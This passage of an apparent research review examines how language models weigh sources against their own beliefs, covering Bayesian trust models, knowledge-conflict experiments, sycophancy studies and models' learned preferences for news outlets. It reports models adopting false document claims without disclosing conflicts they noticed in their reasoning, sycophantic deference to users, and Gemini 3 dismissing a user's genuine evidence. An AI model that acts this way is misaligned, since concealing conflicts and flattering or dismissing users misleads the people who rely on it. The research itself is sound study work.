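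The researchers expect that isolated agents with fixed trust would eventually do best, because they are slow but have no feedback loop to get stuck in. They had not run the simulation long enough to check. They also disagreed about how much the early lead matters. If the hypothesis is that there is a tiger in the forest, a quick answer that is mostly right may be better than a reliable one that takes longer. But a reader that becomes confident too early has a problem whenever its evidence is bad.

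### A wrong belief that nothing tests

Keeping the connection between belief and trust removes the double counting, but it can't correct every false belief. Suppose the reader has no idea whether a source is honest, and considers any degree of unreliability as likely as the same degree of reliability. A long run of denials then has two equally good explanations: H is false and the source is usually right, or H is true and the source is usually wrong. A reader who starts 95% confident in H therefore stays 95% confident after any number of denials, with no error in the arithmetic. Only evidence other than the source's reports about H can show which explanation is more likely, such as a claim by the same source that the reader can check.

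Outcomes would break the circle, but the reader has to learn about them from some source. von Sydow and colleagues point out that outcome-based trust treats the outcome as certain, which raises the question of how the reader knows it. They still think it is useful in practice to distinguish outcome-based trust, because a later result that everyone can see is better established than a test of unknown quality.

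People often use their own judgement, rather than outcomes, to decide which sources to trust. In *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024) model what happens when that judgement is slightly biased. Their agents face a long series of questions and never learn the true answers. On each question, an agent compares what the sources report with what it had already worked out for itself, and it gradually comes to trust the sources that match. The agent follows Bayes' rule throughout, and its only mistake is being certain that its own reasoning is unbiased.

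Small biases can greatly distort an agent's trust in sources, especially when its own reasoning is weak. Suppose the agent's reasoning has a correlation of only 0.10 with the truth. A perfectly accurate source will then have a correlation of 0.10 with that reasoning, and a worthless source should have none. But if a worthless source shares the agent's bias, and its correlation with the agent's reasoning is therefore 0.05, it will look to the agent half as accurate as a perfect source. Gentzkow and colleagues show that agents can end up trusting unreliable sources on their own side more than accurate neutral ones, and can become overconfident in their own reasoning. Seeing a wider range of sources need not help, because the agent judges them all with the same biased reasoning.

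The damage can also spread from one subject to others. In Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, the agents resemble doctors choosing between an established treatment and a new one that is in fact better. Each agent tries whichever treatment it thinks superior and shares its results honestly with everyone. If all of them took these results at face value, they would always end in agreement, though sometimes on the wrong treatment. But they trust each other's evidence less the further apart their beliefs are:

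credence in the evidence = max(1 − d · m · (1 − p), 0)

Here p is the probability the agent gave that result in advance, d is the distance between the two agents' beliefs, and m sets how quickly mistrust grows. With p = 0.75 and m = 2, a report from someone at a distance of 0.2 gets a credence of 0.90. At a distance of 0.5 the credence is 0.75, the same as if nobody had reported anything. At 0.8 it is 0.60, so the agent now thinks the result less likely than it did before hearing about it. (Weatherall and O'Connor also ran a version in which agents ignore such reports and don't move the other way.)

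When mistrust is strong enough, the community splits into stable camps. If agents consider two unrelated questions and measure the distance between their beliefs across both, their answers become correlated. In one set of simulations, half the agents began certain of the truth on the first question and half began certain of the opposite. When the community also split on the second question, the new split followed the old one more closely than it would have if agents had judged the two questions separately. Agents also generally held fewer true beliefs when mistrust was greater. Only agents who favour the new treatment keep testing it, so those who reject it discount the results that could change their minds.

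Weatherall and O'Connor assume the mistrust from the start, so their simulations can't show that real people or machines behave this way. They call the rule arguably reasonable for anyone who trusts their own judgement, and offer the model as an account of how factions could form without a shared ideology. The model does show that plenty of honest evidence is not enough to correct a false belief if readers decide which sources to trust based on which ones agree with them.

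### Polarisation without a circle

Two readers who move further apart after seeing the same evidence may both be reasoning correctly. Henderson and Gebharter work out when this can happen in the Bovens–Hartmann model. A single report cannot make readers' beliefs in H diverge, since an assertion raises everyone's belief and a denial lowers it. It can make their trust in the source diverge, because how surprising each reader finds the report depends on that reader's own view of H.

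Two people's beliefs can also diverge when they hear conflicting reports. For example, Alice puts the probability that a defendant is guilty at 0.75, and Bob puts it at 0.25. Alice thinks the first witness has a 0.6 chance of being reliable and the second 0.4, while Bob thinks the reverse. Both think an unreliable witness would assert guilt 40% of the time. When the first witness asserts guilt and the second denies it, Alice moves up to 0.87 and Bob down to 0.20. If Alice had started at 0.25 and Bob at 0.75, with the same trust in the witnesses, the same testimony would have brought them closer together, with Alice at 0.43 and Bob at 0.70.

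This is rational if Alice and Bob trusted the witnesses to different degrees before either witness spoke, and if that trust did not come from their views on the defendant's guilt. To tell whether two polarised readers are trusting sources circularly, we have to find out where their trust came from, because polarisation alone does not prove it.

Henderson and Gebharter doubt that their model explains the best-known experiment on polarisation, in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read one study suggesting that it deters crime and another suggesting that it doesn't. Both groups became more convinced of what they already thought. The participants read the studies on identically presented cards, so they had no obvious reason to trust one more than the other beforehand. Henderson and Gebharter suggest that the participants may therefore have had to judge the studies by their own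 views. A language model reading an unfamiliar web page may often be in a similar position.

### The Independence principle

Philosophers who write about disagreement have proposed a rule against judging others this way. Under David Christensen's Independence principle, someone deciding how much a contrary opinion should count should judge the other person's reliability without relying on the reasoning behind their own answer. In his well-known example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic divide a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other gets $45. Under the principle, the first friend should not dismiss the second's answer by reasoning that the second must have made a mistake because the correct answer is $43.

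Adam Elga gives a more exact version. Under his rule, before thinking a question through, you estimate how likely you are to be right if you and the other person disagree. If you then do disagree, that estimate should be your confidence in your own answer. Elga argues that without such a rule, a person could side with themselves in a long series of disagreements and conclude from this alone that they were the better judge.

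To apply Elga's rule to the running example, suppose the reader's answers to questions like H are right 95% of the time and the source's 90%, with independent errors. On a yes-or-no question, they disagree when exactly one of them is right. The reader alone is right in 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 of all cases and the source alone in 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045, so after a disagreement the reader should be 0.095 / 0.14, or 68%, confident. This matches the earlier answer, so the rule doesn't change what a calibrated reader concludes. But if the reader's answers to such questions are right only 60% of the time, as in the version of the Wolf example that allowed for turnover in office, the rule lowers its confidence to 14%, however sure it felt. Independence therefore addresses both the wrong starting belief and the double counting, because it makes the reader base its starting confidence on its record rather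 than on the reasoning in dispute.

Thomas Kelly objects that this throws away real evidence. Suppose two people study the same material and only one draws the conclusion it supports. Kelly holds that the material still favours the person who read it correctly, and that a rule based only on each person's general reliability has to treat them alike. The almanac that puts the Moon 400 kilometres away seems to be an even clearer case, because a reader who had to set aside what it knows about the Moon might have no reason to doubt the almanac.

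Christensen argues that in extreme cases we can dismiss what a friend says, such as a claim that each person's share comes to more than the whole bill. Common-sense checks on such claims almost never go wrong, and a friend who disputes one is probably joking or confused. This reasoning doesn't depend on the details of the sum. It also applies to the almanac, because readers who are sure of a basic astronomical fact are seldom wrong about it.

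Kelly's objection is stronger in ordinary cases, where one side may have reasoned better than its record would suggest. But the person who misread the material usually feels just as sure as the person who read it correctly. The evidence on outdated facts suggests that language models' confidence is often a poor guide to their accuracy, so for them the record looks like the safer starting point.

Independence is also hard to apply when a dispute is connected to many others. Elga considers two people who disagree about abortion and about most of the moral and factual questions connected with it. If each sets all of these aside, there may be too little left to judge the other by. Gemini 3's dispute with Karpathy was narrower, although it would have had to set aside its doubts about the articles and thumbnails as well as its belief about the year. It could still have estimated how often users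 who show a chatbot dated news articles have forged them.

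## Keeping a belief when a document contradicts it

Gemini 3's refusal to accept Karpathy's articles is a single, uncontrolled case. Researchers measure how often language models keep an answer that a document contradicts by running knowledge-conflict experiments, which stage the same kind of dispute thousands of times. They first ask the model a question without a document and treat its answer as its belief. Then they ask again with a document that supports a different answer, and count how often the model keeps its answer, switches to the document's, or does something else, such as declining to reply.

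### The early experiments

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, screened out guesses, because a model that is only guessing has no belief to contradict. They had each of eight models write a passage supporting its own answer, then showed it that passage as evidence and asked again. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities in the Wikidata database, the models still changed their answers in 2% to 17% of cases, which the team discarded. The team kept firm beliefs even when they were wrong, as many were, since GPT-4 got nearly half of the PopQA questions wrong.

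Whether a model keeps its belief depends greatly on how researchers write the contradicting document. Earlier teams swapped one name for another in an existing text, which can produce a passage that makes London the capital of the United States but still places the Washington Monument there. ChatGPT still answered Washington. When Xie and colleagues had ChatGPT write a coherent false passage from scratch, models largely stopped keeping their original answers. Shown two such passages and nothing else, GPT-4 kept its own answer in only 8.9% of the PopQA cases where it chose either that answer or the passages' answer, and ChatGPT did so in 3.7%.

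When given one passage supporting its answer and one contradicting it, GPT-4 kept its answer 65.4% of the time and ChatGPT 43.0%. Two equally good sources that contradict each other should leave a reader's belief roughly unchanged, so a model with a firm answer should nearly always keep it. By that standard both models gave up their answers too easily, so Xie and colleagues' description of the results as confirmation bias is doubtful. The order of the passages also affected some models more than any view about sources could justify. PaLM 2, an older Google model, kept its answer 38.6% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 72.2% when it came last.

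In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) varied how far the document departed from the truth. They took 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, and altered the answer in the accompanying page to different degrees. They multiplied some numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, and a name like Bob Green could become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface. In one case, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, when the reference answer was 30 mg. It accepted the answer in the original page and in one altered to 45 mg, but kept its own answer when the page gave 3, 12 or 300 mg.

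That case fits the general pattern, in which models followed a page less often the further its figure was from the truth. They also followed it less often when they were more confident in their own answer. For every ten percentage points of probability a model added to its own answer, the rate fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. When the model was right and the page wrong, GPT-4o adopted the page's answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. When the page was right and the model wrong, each kept its own answer only about 4% of the time.

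A reader who follows Bayes' rule also needs more evidence to give up a firm belief, and should also suspect an error when a dose is ten times the expected one, so neither pattern is a sign of circular trust. But relying on confidence is still risky. Wu and colleagues tried a rule that kept the model's own answer whenever the model was relatively more confident without the page than with it. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but it became four times as likely to keep a wrong answer when the page was correct.

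### What the prompt asks for

Whether a model keeps its answer also depends on its instructions. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) gave models true and false passages about news events, varying only the prompt. One prompt told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to give the answer it believed correct if they conflicted. Another told it to check the passage's reliability, then either answer from the passage or decline. On events from before the models' training cutoffs, GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer 74.8% of the time when told to check the passage, compared with 42.7% under the first prompt. For o4-mini, the rates were 87.0% and 33.9%. The instruction to check also lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because it declined to answer.

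The instruction to prioritise the passage, rather than the request for a check, seems to make models adopt false answers. On 902 questions about later events, models adopted more false answers when told only to prioritise the passage, and all five models tested adopted fewer when the prompt also asked for a check. A prompt that warned of misleading passages and told models to prioritise their own knowledge recovered between 82.5% and 98.9% of the correct answers lost on questions about the earlier events, with almost no loss of accuracy on true passages. The rate at which a model keeps its answer therefore partly measures how it follows instructions, and rates from experiments with different prompts are not comparable.

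### Adopting a false answer, silently or not

Luo and colleagues made false documents that were harder to dismiss than a text with a swapped name. For each of 86 questions, a language model had picked the most believable wrong answer, and another model wrote a passage supporting it. The second model wasn't told whether the answer was right, so it had no reason to hedge. The team then had the passage rewritten at three levels of formality: a three-sentence social media post, an encyclopaedia-style article with citations, and a formal paper with a bibliography. One question is about a young man with a stab wound to the chest who needs pericardiocentesis (draining fluid from around the heart). The false documents recommend draining the space around the lungs instead. The social media post attributes this advice to an invented trauma surgeon and shows 428 reactions.

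The five models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Of its own documents, the team used only the encyclopaedia-style articles in the multiple-choice test, where about a third of responses flagged the conflict. The models usually chose the false answer, both on these articles and on questions derived from the work of Xie and colleagues. They resisted more on FaithEval, a benchmark with more blatant false claims. GPT-5.4 and Claude kept their own answers most often. The psychology documents misled the models most and received the fewest flags.

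All five models were much more likely to keep the correct answer when they flagged the conflict. Flagging the conflict may help a model resist the document, since the models wrote a short justification before giving their answer. Or an implausible document may simply make models more likely both to flag the conflict and to keep their answer.

When models adopted a document's claim, they usually didn't mention that it conflicted with what they knew. They may never have made the comparison, although some models noted conflicts in their reasoning and left them out of their replies. In other cases, most visibly with Gemini and Qwen, the model flagged the conflict and adopted the claim anyway. This is a different failure, and the opposite of using a belief to dismiss evidence against it. Prompting a model to recall its own answer might help with silent adoption, but a model that has already noticed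 the conflict needs a better way to resolve it.

Luo and colleagues also put the documents into realistic requests, such as expanding someone's study notes or updating a hospital's trauma protocol. Claude became less willing to carry out the request as the document became more formal. This is the opposite of what we would expect if Claude trusted documents for looking authoritative. Because the formal versions also contained more detail to object to, however, the test does not isolate the effect of appearance. The other models mostly complied whatever the format, though GPT-5.4 tended to correct the claim as well.

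Plausibility had a clearer effect. The five models rated how well each document's central claim fitted established knowledge, on a scale from 0 to 3. They flagged the conflict in nearly all responses to the least plausible documents, but in only about a quarter of responses to the most plausible ones. Models therefore tend not to mention the errors that users are also least likely to notice. Sometimes a model rated a document as fully plausible and still objected when asked to act on it, so ratings can't safely replace observing the model's behavior.

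### The user as another source

In a chat, a model often has to weigh both a user's opinion and a document against its own knowledge. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) studied all three together in 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, which are no longer among the strongest. Before each multiple-choice question on common sense or school mathematics, they added a claim that a particular answer was correct, attributed to the user or to a document, or one claim from each.

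They then estimated how much each source changed the odds of a correct answer. For GPT-4o on the common-sense questions, already knowing the answer multiplied the odds by about 70, a correct document by about 11 and a correct user by about 8. Documents had more influence than users in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set. In the Llama family, only the versions trained further to follow instructions favoured documents on average. This preference nearly disappeared when the claims included details from the question instead of just naming an answer, perhaps because more convincing text distracts the model from the label showing its source.

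Li and colleagues call a model "impressionable" if it usually accepts a correct claim when its own answer was wrong, but also usually abandons a correct answer when the claim is wrong. Between 67% and 96% of the models were impressionable, depending on the source and question set. On average, models accepted 78% to 90% of corrections but kept only 31% to 41% of their correct answers when given a false claim. After training on a mixture of such conflicts, Qwen3-8B kept 67% of its correct answers, up from 18%, but accepted only 65% of corrections, down from 92%.

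Newer models face the same trade-off. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) examined sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with a user's mistaken beliefs. Many researchers attribute it to training that rewards models for pleasing people. They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Shapira and colleagues took exam-style questions that the models answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a wrong option. They kept the wrong option the same but attributed the endorsement to different sources, including the user, an unnamed acquaintance, a professor and a textbook.

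Credible outside sources changed the models' answers far more often than users did. In another test, the prompt gave the source's past accuracy as 20%, 50% or 90%, and models adopted its answer more often as the figure rose. When the user and a more credible source endorsed different wrong options, models that changed their answer mostly chose the source's option. Telling the model that the user would see its reply, rather than only a private grader, made little difference, so sycophancy seems to explain little of this behaviour. Every claim contradicted the model, but the weight it received still depended on who made it, which is evidence that trust does not depend on agreement alone.

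In a comparison of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, half the questions were ones the model had first got wrong, and for these the added claim gave the right answer. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, against 78% for Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also adopted suggestions from experts, textbooks and tools only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5, so its apparent resistance to sycophancy may be a general reluctance to change its answers. System prompts that discouraged sycophancy also made models less responsive to credible sources.

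Shapira and colleagues found a partial explanation inside two small open models. They selected 1,000 weights, out of billions, solely for their role in supporting deference to users, and set them to zero. The models then deferred less to users but also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources, while their general abilities stayed largely intact.

### Why a kept answer does not prove circular trust

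A model can think highly of a source and still find one of its claims too improbable, so Opus 5 doesn't necessarily distrust professors when it rejects what they say. Suppose a question has ten options and the source is right 90% of the time, spreading its errors evenly over the wrong options. A reader is 99% sure of one option, with the remaining 1% spread evenly over the others, and the source picks one of those. Before rescaling, the reader's option has a weight of 0.99 × 0.1/9 = 0.011, and the source's has 0.01/9 × 0.9 = 0.001. The reader should keep its answer and be about 91% sure of it. A reader who trusted the source equally but began at 80% should switch, because the source's option would then be about 65% likely.

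A model may also keep its answer because it never properly read the evidence. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, studied 225 facts that changed after the models' training and let the models search the web for the current answer. In one search about PayPal's chief executive, GPT-5.6 Luna received 18 results and opened none. It then confirmed the former chief executive's name, although his successor had taken over five months earlier.

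Across seven model configurations given the same search results, 6.4% of answers were outdated when the model opened no page, compared with 1.3% when it cited a page it had opened. On 50 claims about sport, one open model endorsed the outdated version 14 times when it had to find the right page itself, and never when Walters and colleagues put that page in its prompt. The model had not opened any page in those 14 cases, so they don't show that it distrusted the pages.

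In the earlier example, a reader believes H with probability 0.95 and a source denies it. All four readers below still answer H, so we can learn little from the final answer.

| Reader | Trust before the denial | Belief in H after it | Trust after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates correctly | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| Counts the denial twice | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| Distrusted the source from the start | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
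| Did not read the document | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

Only the reader who counts the denial twice is reasoning in a circle. An experimenter who records the reader's final probability as well as its answer can distinguish it from a reader who updates correctly, but hardly from one who distrusted the source all along. To make that second distinction, the experimenter also needs to know how much the reader trusted the source before the source made the disputed claim.

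### Measuring what the answer leaves out

Some experiments already record the model's confidence as well as its answer. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-4o's average confidence on science questions fell from 0.925 without evidence to 0.875 with false evidence. But this is confidence in whatever answer the model gives, so if the model switches answers, the figure no longer describes its original belief. Li and colleagues recorded the probability of every option. On the common-sense questions, false claims lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 7.3 bits, equivalent to dividing it by about 160. A model can lose a lot of confidence without changing its answer, and counting answers would miss this.

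Trust before the dispute is harder to measure, because models' stated ratings are an imperfect guide to their behaviour. An experimenter could supply the source's record. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* gives fictional informants identical records and keeps the claim fixed while the informant changes. An experimenter could also have the source answer questions on which the model has no view, and measure how far the model moves toward the source's answers. Repeating this with new questions after the dispute would show how much trust the source had lost. Experiments that measure trust after a source agrees with a model use a similar comparison. The experimenter should also ask the model what the document claimed, to check that the model read it.

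These measurements would allow a more direct test for double counting, in which a reader gives a denial less weight the more firmly it already holds the belief. An experimenter could give a model denials from sources with identical records, on questions where its confidence differs, and compare the factor by which each denial multiplies the model's odds against its answer. The questions would need to be of the same kind, so that an unreliable source was as likely to deny one belief as another. If the factor shrank as the model's confidence grew, that would suggest the strength of the model's belief was affecting how much weight it gave the evidence. ClashEval found that confident models resist contradiction more, but that doesn't show double counting, because a model that always applied the same factor would also keep its answer more often when it was more confident.

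## Where a model's trust in a source comes from

To tell whether a model is reasoning in a circle, an experimenter needs to know how much the model trusted the source before the source contradicted it. That trust can come from training, where a model learns to treat some newspapers, journals and websites as more reliable than others. It can also come from the conversation, if the model starts to trust whoever agrees with it.

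### Opinions learned in training

Khan, Amani and colleagues looked for learned opinions of this kind in twelve models from six developers (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026). They took pairs of news stories with the same content, attached a different outlet's name to each, and asked the model which story showed higher journalistic standards. They repeated this for every pair of outlets to get each model's ranking of the outlets. They did the same with research papers and journals, and with products and online shops.

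Larger models such as GPT-4.1 Mini and Phi-4 had clear favourites, while the smallest Llama and Qwen models hardly distinguished between outlets. Models with strong preferences mostly ranked the outlets in a similar order. Some preferences were sensible. Papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of their comparisons on medicine but 19% on computer vision. It is harder to defend GPT-4.1 Nano's preference for Associated Press Fact Check, which it chose 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% under its handle on X.

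In a more realistic test, Khan and colleagues had models choose between three articles about the same event, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Across 3,855 events, they showed the outlets' names, hid them, or swapped them between articles. The choices depended heavily on the names. Models that seldom chose right-leaning stories chose them when they carried a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name, so agreement with the articles alone cannot explain their choices. Telling the models not to favour any news source had little effect and sometimes increased their preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets.

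Such preferences also affect agents that do their own searching. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had twelve models search the web for products, hotels and papers. They compared items from different sites that met the same requirements and appeared at the same place in the list. All twelve models favoured Walmart. Ten favoured Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia, a similar site.

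The team then compared pairs of items in which one met a requirement that the other didn't. When a model chose only one of the two, it typically chose the worse item 19% of the time if it had no clear preference between the sites. This rose to 68% when the worse item came from a preferred site and the better one from a site the model avoided, and fell to 2% when the sites were reversed. The items could still have differed in ways the list of requirements missed. But when Song and colleagues kept an item's text fixed and changed only the site's name, every model chose it more often under a preferred name.

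They also showed that training can create such a preference. When they trained models on pairs of items in which the better item came from one source more often than not, the models learned to prefer that source. Balancing the pairs weakened an existing preference. Trust learned this way need not be circular, because it depends on how well the source's items met the requirements, not on whether the source agreed with the model. It does harm when the model keeps relying on the source's name even though it can tell that the other item is better.

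A model can also trust a source it knows nothing about except a label. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) tested four models on yes-or-no questions after telling them that a group of friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer. That answer was right half the time, regardless of the label. When nine experts backed a wrong answer, the models followed them on 36.5% of reading-comprehension questions, compared with 16.0% when nine other language models backed it. On moral questions, the figures were 63.9% and 38.7%.

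Friends had about as much influence as other language models, so the word "expert" seems to have mattered more than whether the source was human. When a friend and a language model disagreed, models that changed their answers mostly adopted the language model's answer. Bajaj and Tiganj never described a language model as an expert, so their results don't show whether models would defer more to a human expert than to an artificial one. But the prompts said nothing else about the experts, so the extra deference must come from what the models learned about experts in general during training. Training probably also explains why Schuster and colleagues found that models ranked governments above newspapers and newspapers above individuals.

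### Where the opinion takes effect

Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, traced one of these opinions inside a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text. They made screenshots of six neutral news articles, changed only the outlet's name at the top, and asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether the outlet was a credible, trustworthy news source. On average, the model's odds of answering yes ranged from about 560 to 1 for the *New York Times* to about 1 to 100 for the *National Enquirer*. The outlets ranked in much the same order when the model saw their logos without their names.

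The model's order also largely matched the ratings that the organisation Media Bias/Fact Check gives news outlets. The correlation was 0.88, but with only eight outlets, plausible values run from 0.26 to 1.00. One clear mistake was the *Daily Mail*. The model treated it as credible and placed it above the *Daily Mirror*, but Media Bias/Fact Check gives it a low rating, below the *Mirror*'s.

To find where the model forms this judgement, Liao and Cao ran it on the same article twice, first under the *Daily Mail*'s name and then under the *Enquirer*'s. They then copied its internal state at a single layer from the first run into the second. Copying a state from roughly the first 60% of the model's 28 layers hardly changed the answer. From layer 19, copying began to raise the *Enquirer*'s credibility, and by layer 21 it changed the answer from no to yes. InternVL3-8B, a model from another developer,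 showed the same change at about the same relative depth. The opinion starts to determine the answer in these layers, but the weights that store it may be elsewhere, because the experiment copied only the state at the end of the input, where the model produces its reply.

Liao and Cao also wrote a well-sourced and a badly sourced version of each article. The outlet's name affected the model's judgement about 1.8 times as much as the sourcing. On average, the model judged badly sourced articles credible under the four respected names and well-sourced ones not credible under the other four. Liao and Cao conclude that the model defers to the outlet over the evidence, but they had asked about the news source, and one badly sourced article is fairly weak evidence about the *New York Times*. When they asked whether the article cited specific sources, the model's answer depended on the text and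 hardly at all on the outlet's name.

In Liao and Cao's test, a one-sentence instruction to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the effect of the outlet's name by 89%. This is surprising because the instruction in Khan and colleagues' test failed. The two tests used different models and tasks, but the instructions also differed in that Liao and Cao told the model what to rely on instead.

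### Beliefs and trust from the same text

Yang and Menczer (2023) tested the accuracy of these learned opinions in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, which they later extended to newer models. They gave nine models the web addresses of 7,523 news sites, and the models rated each site's credibility from 0 to 1 or replied that they didn't know the site. Some ratings were based on mistakes. For example, five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's.

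On the 3,077 sites that every model rated, the models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.50 with human experts' ratings and 0.79 with each other. If the models shared only what they got right by the experts' standard, their ratings would correlate with each other at only about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. So they seem to share many errors. Very noisy expert ratings could produce the same pattern, but the six sets of ratings behind the expert scores largely agree. A second model's rating of a website therefore adds much less to the first model's than an expert's rating would.

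Yang and Menczer suggest that models summarise what their training text says about each outlet, and that different models learn from much the same text. GPT-4o, for instance, justified a perfect score for Reuters by calling it well established and widely respected. How often an outlet is mentioned doesn't explain its rating. Khan and colleagues searched ten collections of training text for outlets' names alongside the phrase "journalistic standards", and found that Fox News appeared often but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC ranked high despite fewer mentions. Later training also affects models' preferences, which differed markedly between a DeepSeek model and a Meta model built from the same Llama base.

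If a model learns its opinions of sources from training text, it learns them from the same place as its beliefs about the world, and often from the same writers. Suppose many of those writers believe a claim H, praise the outlets that repeat it, and call the outlets that deny it unreliable. The model could then learn to believe H and to distrust the outlets that deny it, without ever comparing an outlet's claims with its own beliefs.

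In the running example, a reader who believed H at 0.95 and trusted a source at 0.80 lowered its belief to 0.68 when the source denied H. If training had instead left the reader with a trust of 0.29, the same denial would lower its belief only to 0.91. The reader who counted the denial twice also ended up at 0.91, but this one counts it once and does the arithmetic correctly. The circularity was already in its trust before it opened the document, because that low trust comes from the source's denial of H. For the same reason, Bovens and Hartmann's assumption that belief and trust start out independent fails here.

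The writers may be right about H. Outlets that deny well-established facts deserve less trust, and it is useful for a model to learn to distrust them. But the model's own opinions can't establish whether H is such a fact, because its belief in H and its distrust of the outlets that deny it would seem just as well supported if H were false.

To measure political bias in the models' ratings, Yang and Menczer took 2,683 sites with a measurable political leaning in the United States and subtracted the experts' rating of each site from the model's. By default, seven of the nine models favoured left-leaning sites. The ratings alone can't show whether the models hold left-leaning views and trust sites that share them, or absorbed the opinions of writers who trusted those sites.

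Yang and Menczer also told each model that it was a Democrat, an Independent or a Republican. All nine models favoured right-leaning sites when told they were Republicans, and all but one favoured left-leaning sites when told they were Democrats. The training and the sites stayed the same, so the assigned viewpoint must have caused the change. This is the closest these studies come to testing whether changing a model's beliefs changes which sources it trusts. But a model told to be a Republican may just predict how Republicans would rate each site, without adopting their beliefs.

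### Agreement during a conversation

A model might also come to trust a source during use because the source agrees with it. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) tested this. It used the same formula as Olsson's model for the chance that a speaker makes a given statement, and derived from it an approximate form of Bayesian updating that revises the listener's opinion and its trust in the speaker together. This rule predicts that agreement should raise trust and disagreement should lower it. It also predicts that when a statement is surprising, the listener should make the larger change to whichever it was less certain of, its opinion or its trust in the speaker.

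For example, suppose that the listener is 95% sure of its opinion, thinks the speaker is right 80% of the time, and hears the speaker disagree. In the rule's own units, the change is 1.10 for trust and 0.27 for opinion, so trust changes about four times as much. If the listener is 80% sure of its opinion and thinks the speaker is right 95% of the time, the two figures swap, and its opinion changes more. (The rule then adjusts both for how settled each estimate already is.)

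The experiment on trust used GPT-5.6 Luna and twenty themes on which people reasonably differ, such as whether difficulty is a necessary part of a good education. Caticha and colleagues first asked for the model's opinion on a theme. In later prompts, they reminded the model of this opinion, told it that it held the opinion either firmly or tentatively, and showed it two to five earlier statements by another agent. The share of these statements that agreed with the model varied. The researchers did not describe the agent as reliable or unreliable.

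The model then rated the chance, from 0 to 100, that the agent's judgement on the theme was sound. A second version of the prompt added a statement from the agent that strongly agreed or strongly disagreed with the model, and the model rated the agent again. To measure the model's confidence in its own opinion, the team asked it how likely a different agent known to have sound judgement would be to share that opinion.

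The model generally trusted the other agent more after it agreed and less after it disagreed. The test combined 20 themes, two levels of firmness and nine mixtures of earlier statements, which gave 356 combinations after four were dropped for lack of suitable material. Testing each combination with one agreeing and one disagreeing statement produced 712 changes in trust. These had a correlation of 0.85 with the changes the rule predicted, and 86.0% were in the predicted direction, while about 100 were in the wrong direction.

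The result is weaker evidence for the second prediction, that the less certain quantity changes more. Much of the correlation could come from predicting the direction of change correctly. The first rating is also used to calculate both the predicted and the measured change, so random variation in that rating would produce some correlation by itself. The team measured changes of opinion in a separate experiment, which used fictional historical records and an analyst whose past accuracy the prompt stated. The rule also correctly predicted the direction of 94.7% of the 550 changes in that experiment. But no single test shows whether the model would revise its opinion or its trust.

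The experiment also doesn't show that the model's trust is circular. The model had only the other agent's statements to judge it by, and the themes were matters of opinion with no later outcome to check, so it could hardly have based its rating on anything but agreement. It was also rating the agent's judgement on the disputed theme, and anyone who holds an opinion must think that people who reject it are probably wrong about that theme. Finally, the rule comes from Bayes' rule, so a model that follows it is doing roughly what a careful reader should do after a single statement. All of these results come from one model at its low reasoning setting.

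The same rule can go wrong over many statements. Caticha and colleagues simulated groups of 400 agents that began with random opinions and levels of trust. As the agents repeatedly heard each other's views and applied the rule, each group split into two camps that trusted their own members and distrusted the other side. The agents had no outside information that could have corrected either camp. The rule also treats opinion and trust as independent again after each statement. This shortcut led to double counting in Olsson's model and may have contributed to the split here.

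Models use outcomes when they can see them. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 324 tasks with an imperfect partner. At each of three stages, the model decided whether to rely on the partner, check its work, help it or take over, and then saw any results that choice revealed. The prompts stated how the partner behaved and what each action cost, so the researchers could calculate the best choice. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of tasks, while the other models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%.

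In many of the errors, models took the evidence into account but acted on it poorly. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its decision exactly when it should have in all 36 pairs of histories designed to test this. But in one task it bought a more expensive contract than it needed, whether the partner had succeeded or failed. So models can base trust on results, and GPT-5.6 Luna may have relied on agreement partly because it had no results to go on.

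### Agreement and credentials in human judges

Even when people have other evidence about whether to trust a source, they can give more weight to whether it agrees with them. For *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople’s judgments of expertise*, Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker (2026) asked 1,776 people how far they trusted a fictional researcher who had written a best-selling book on abortion. The researcher had either a medical degree and long experience of the subject, or a degree in mechanical engineering and less experience. Some participants read that the researcher shared their view on abortion, some read that the researcher held the opposite view, and some read nothing about the researcher's view.

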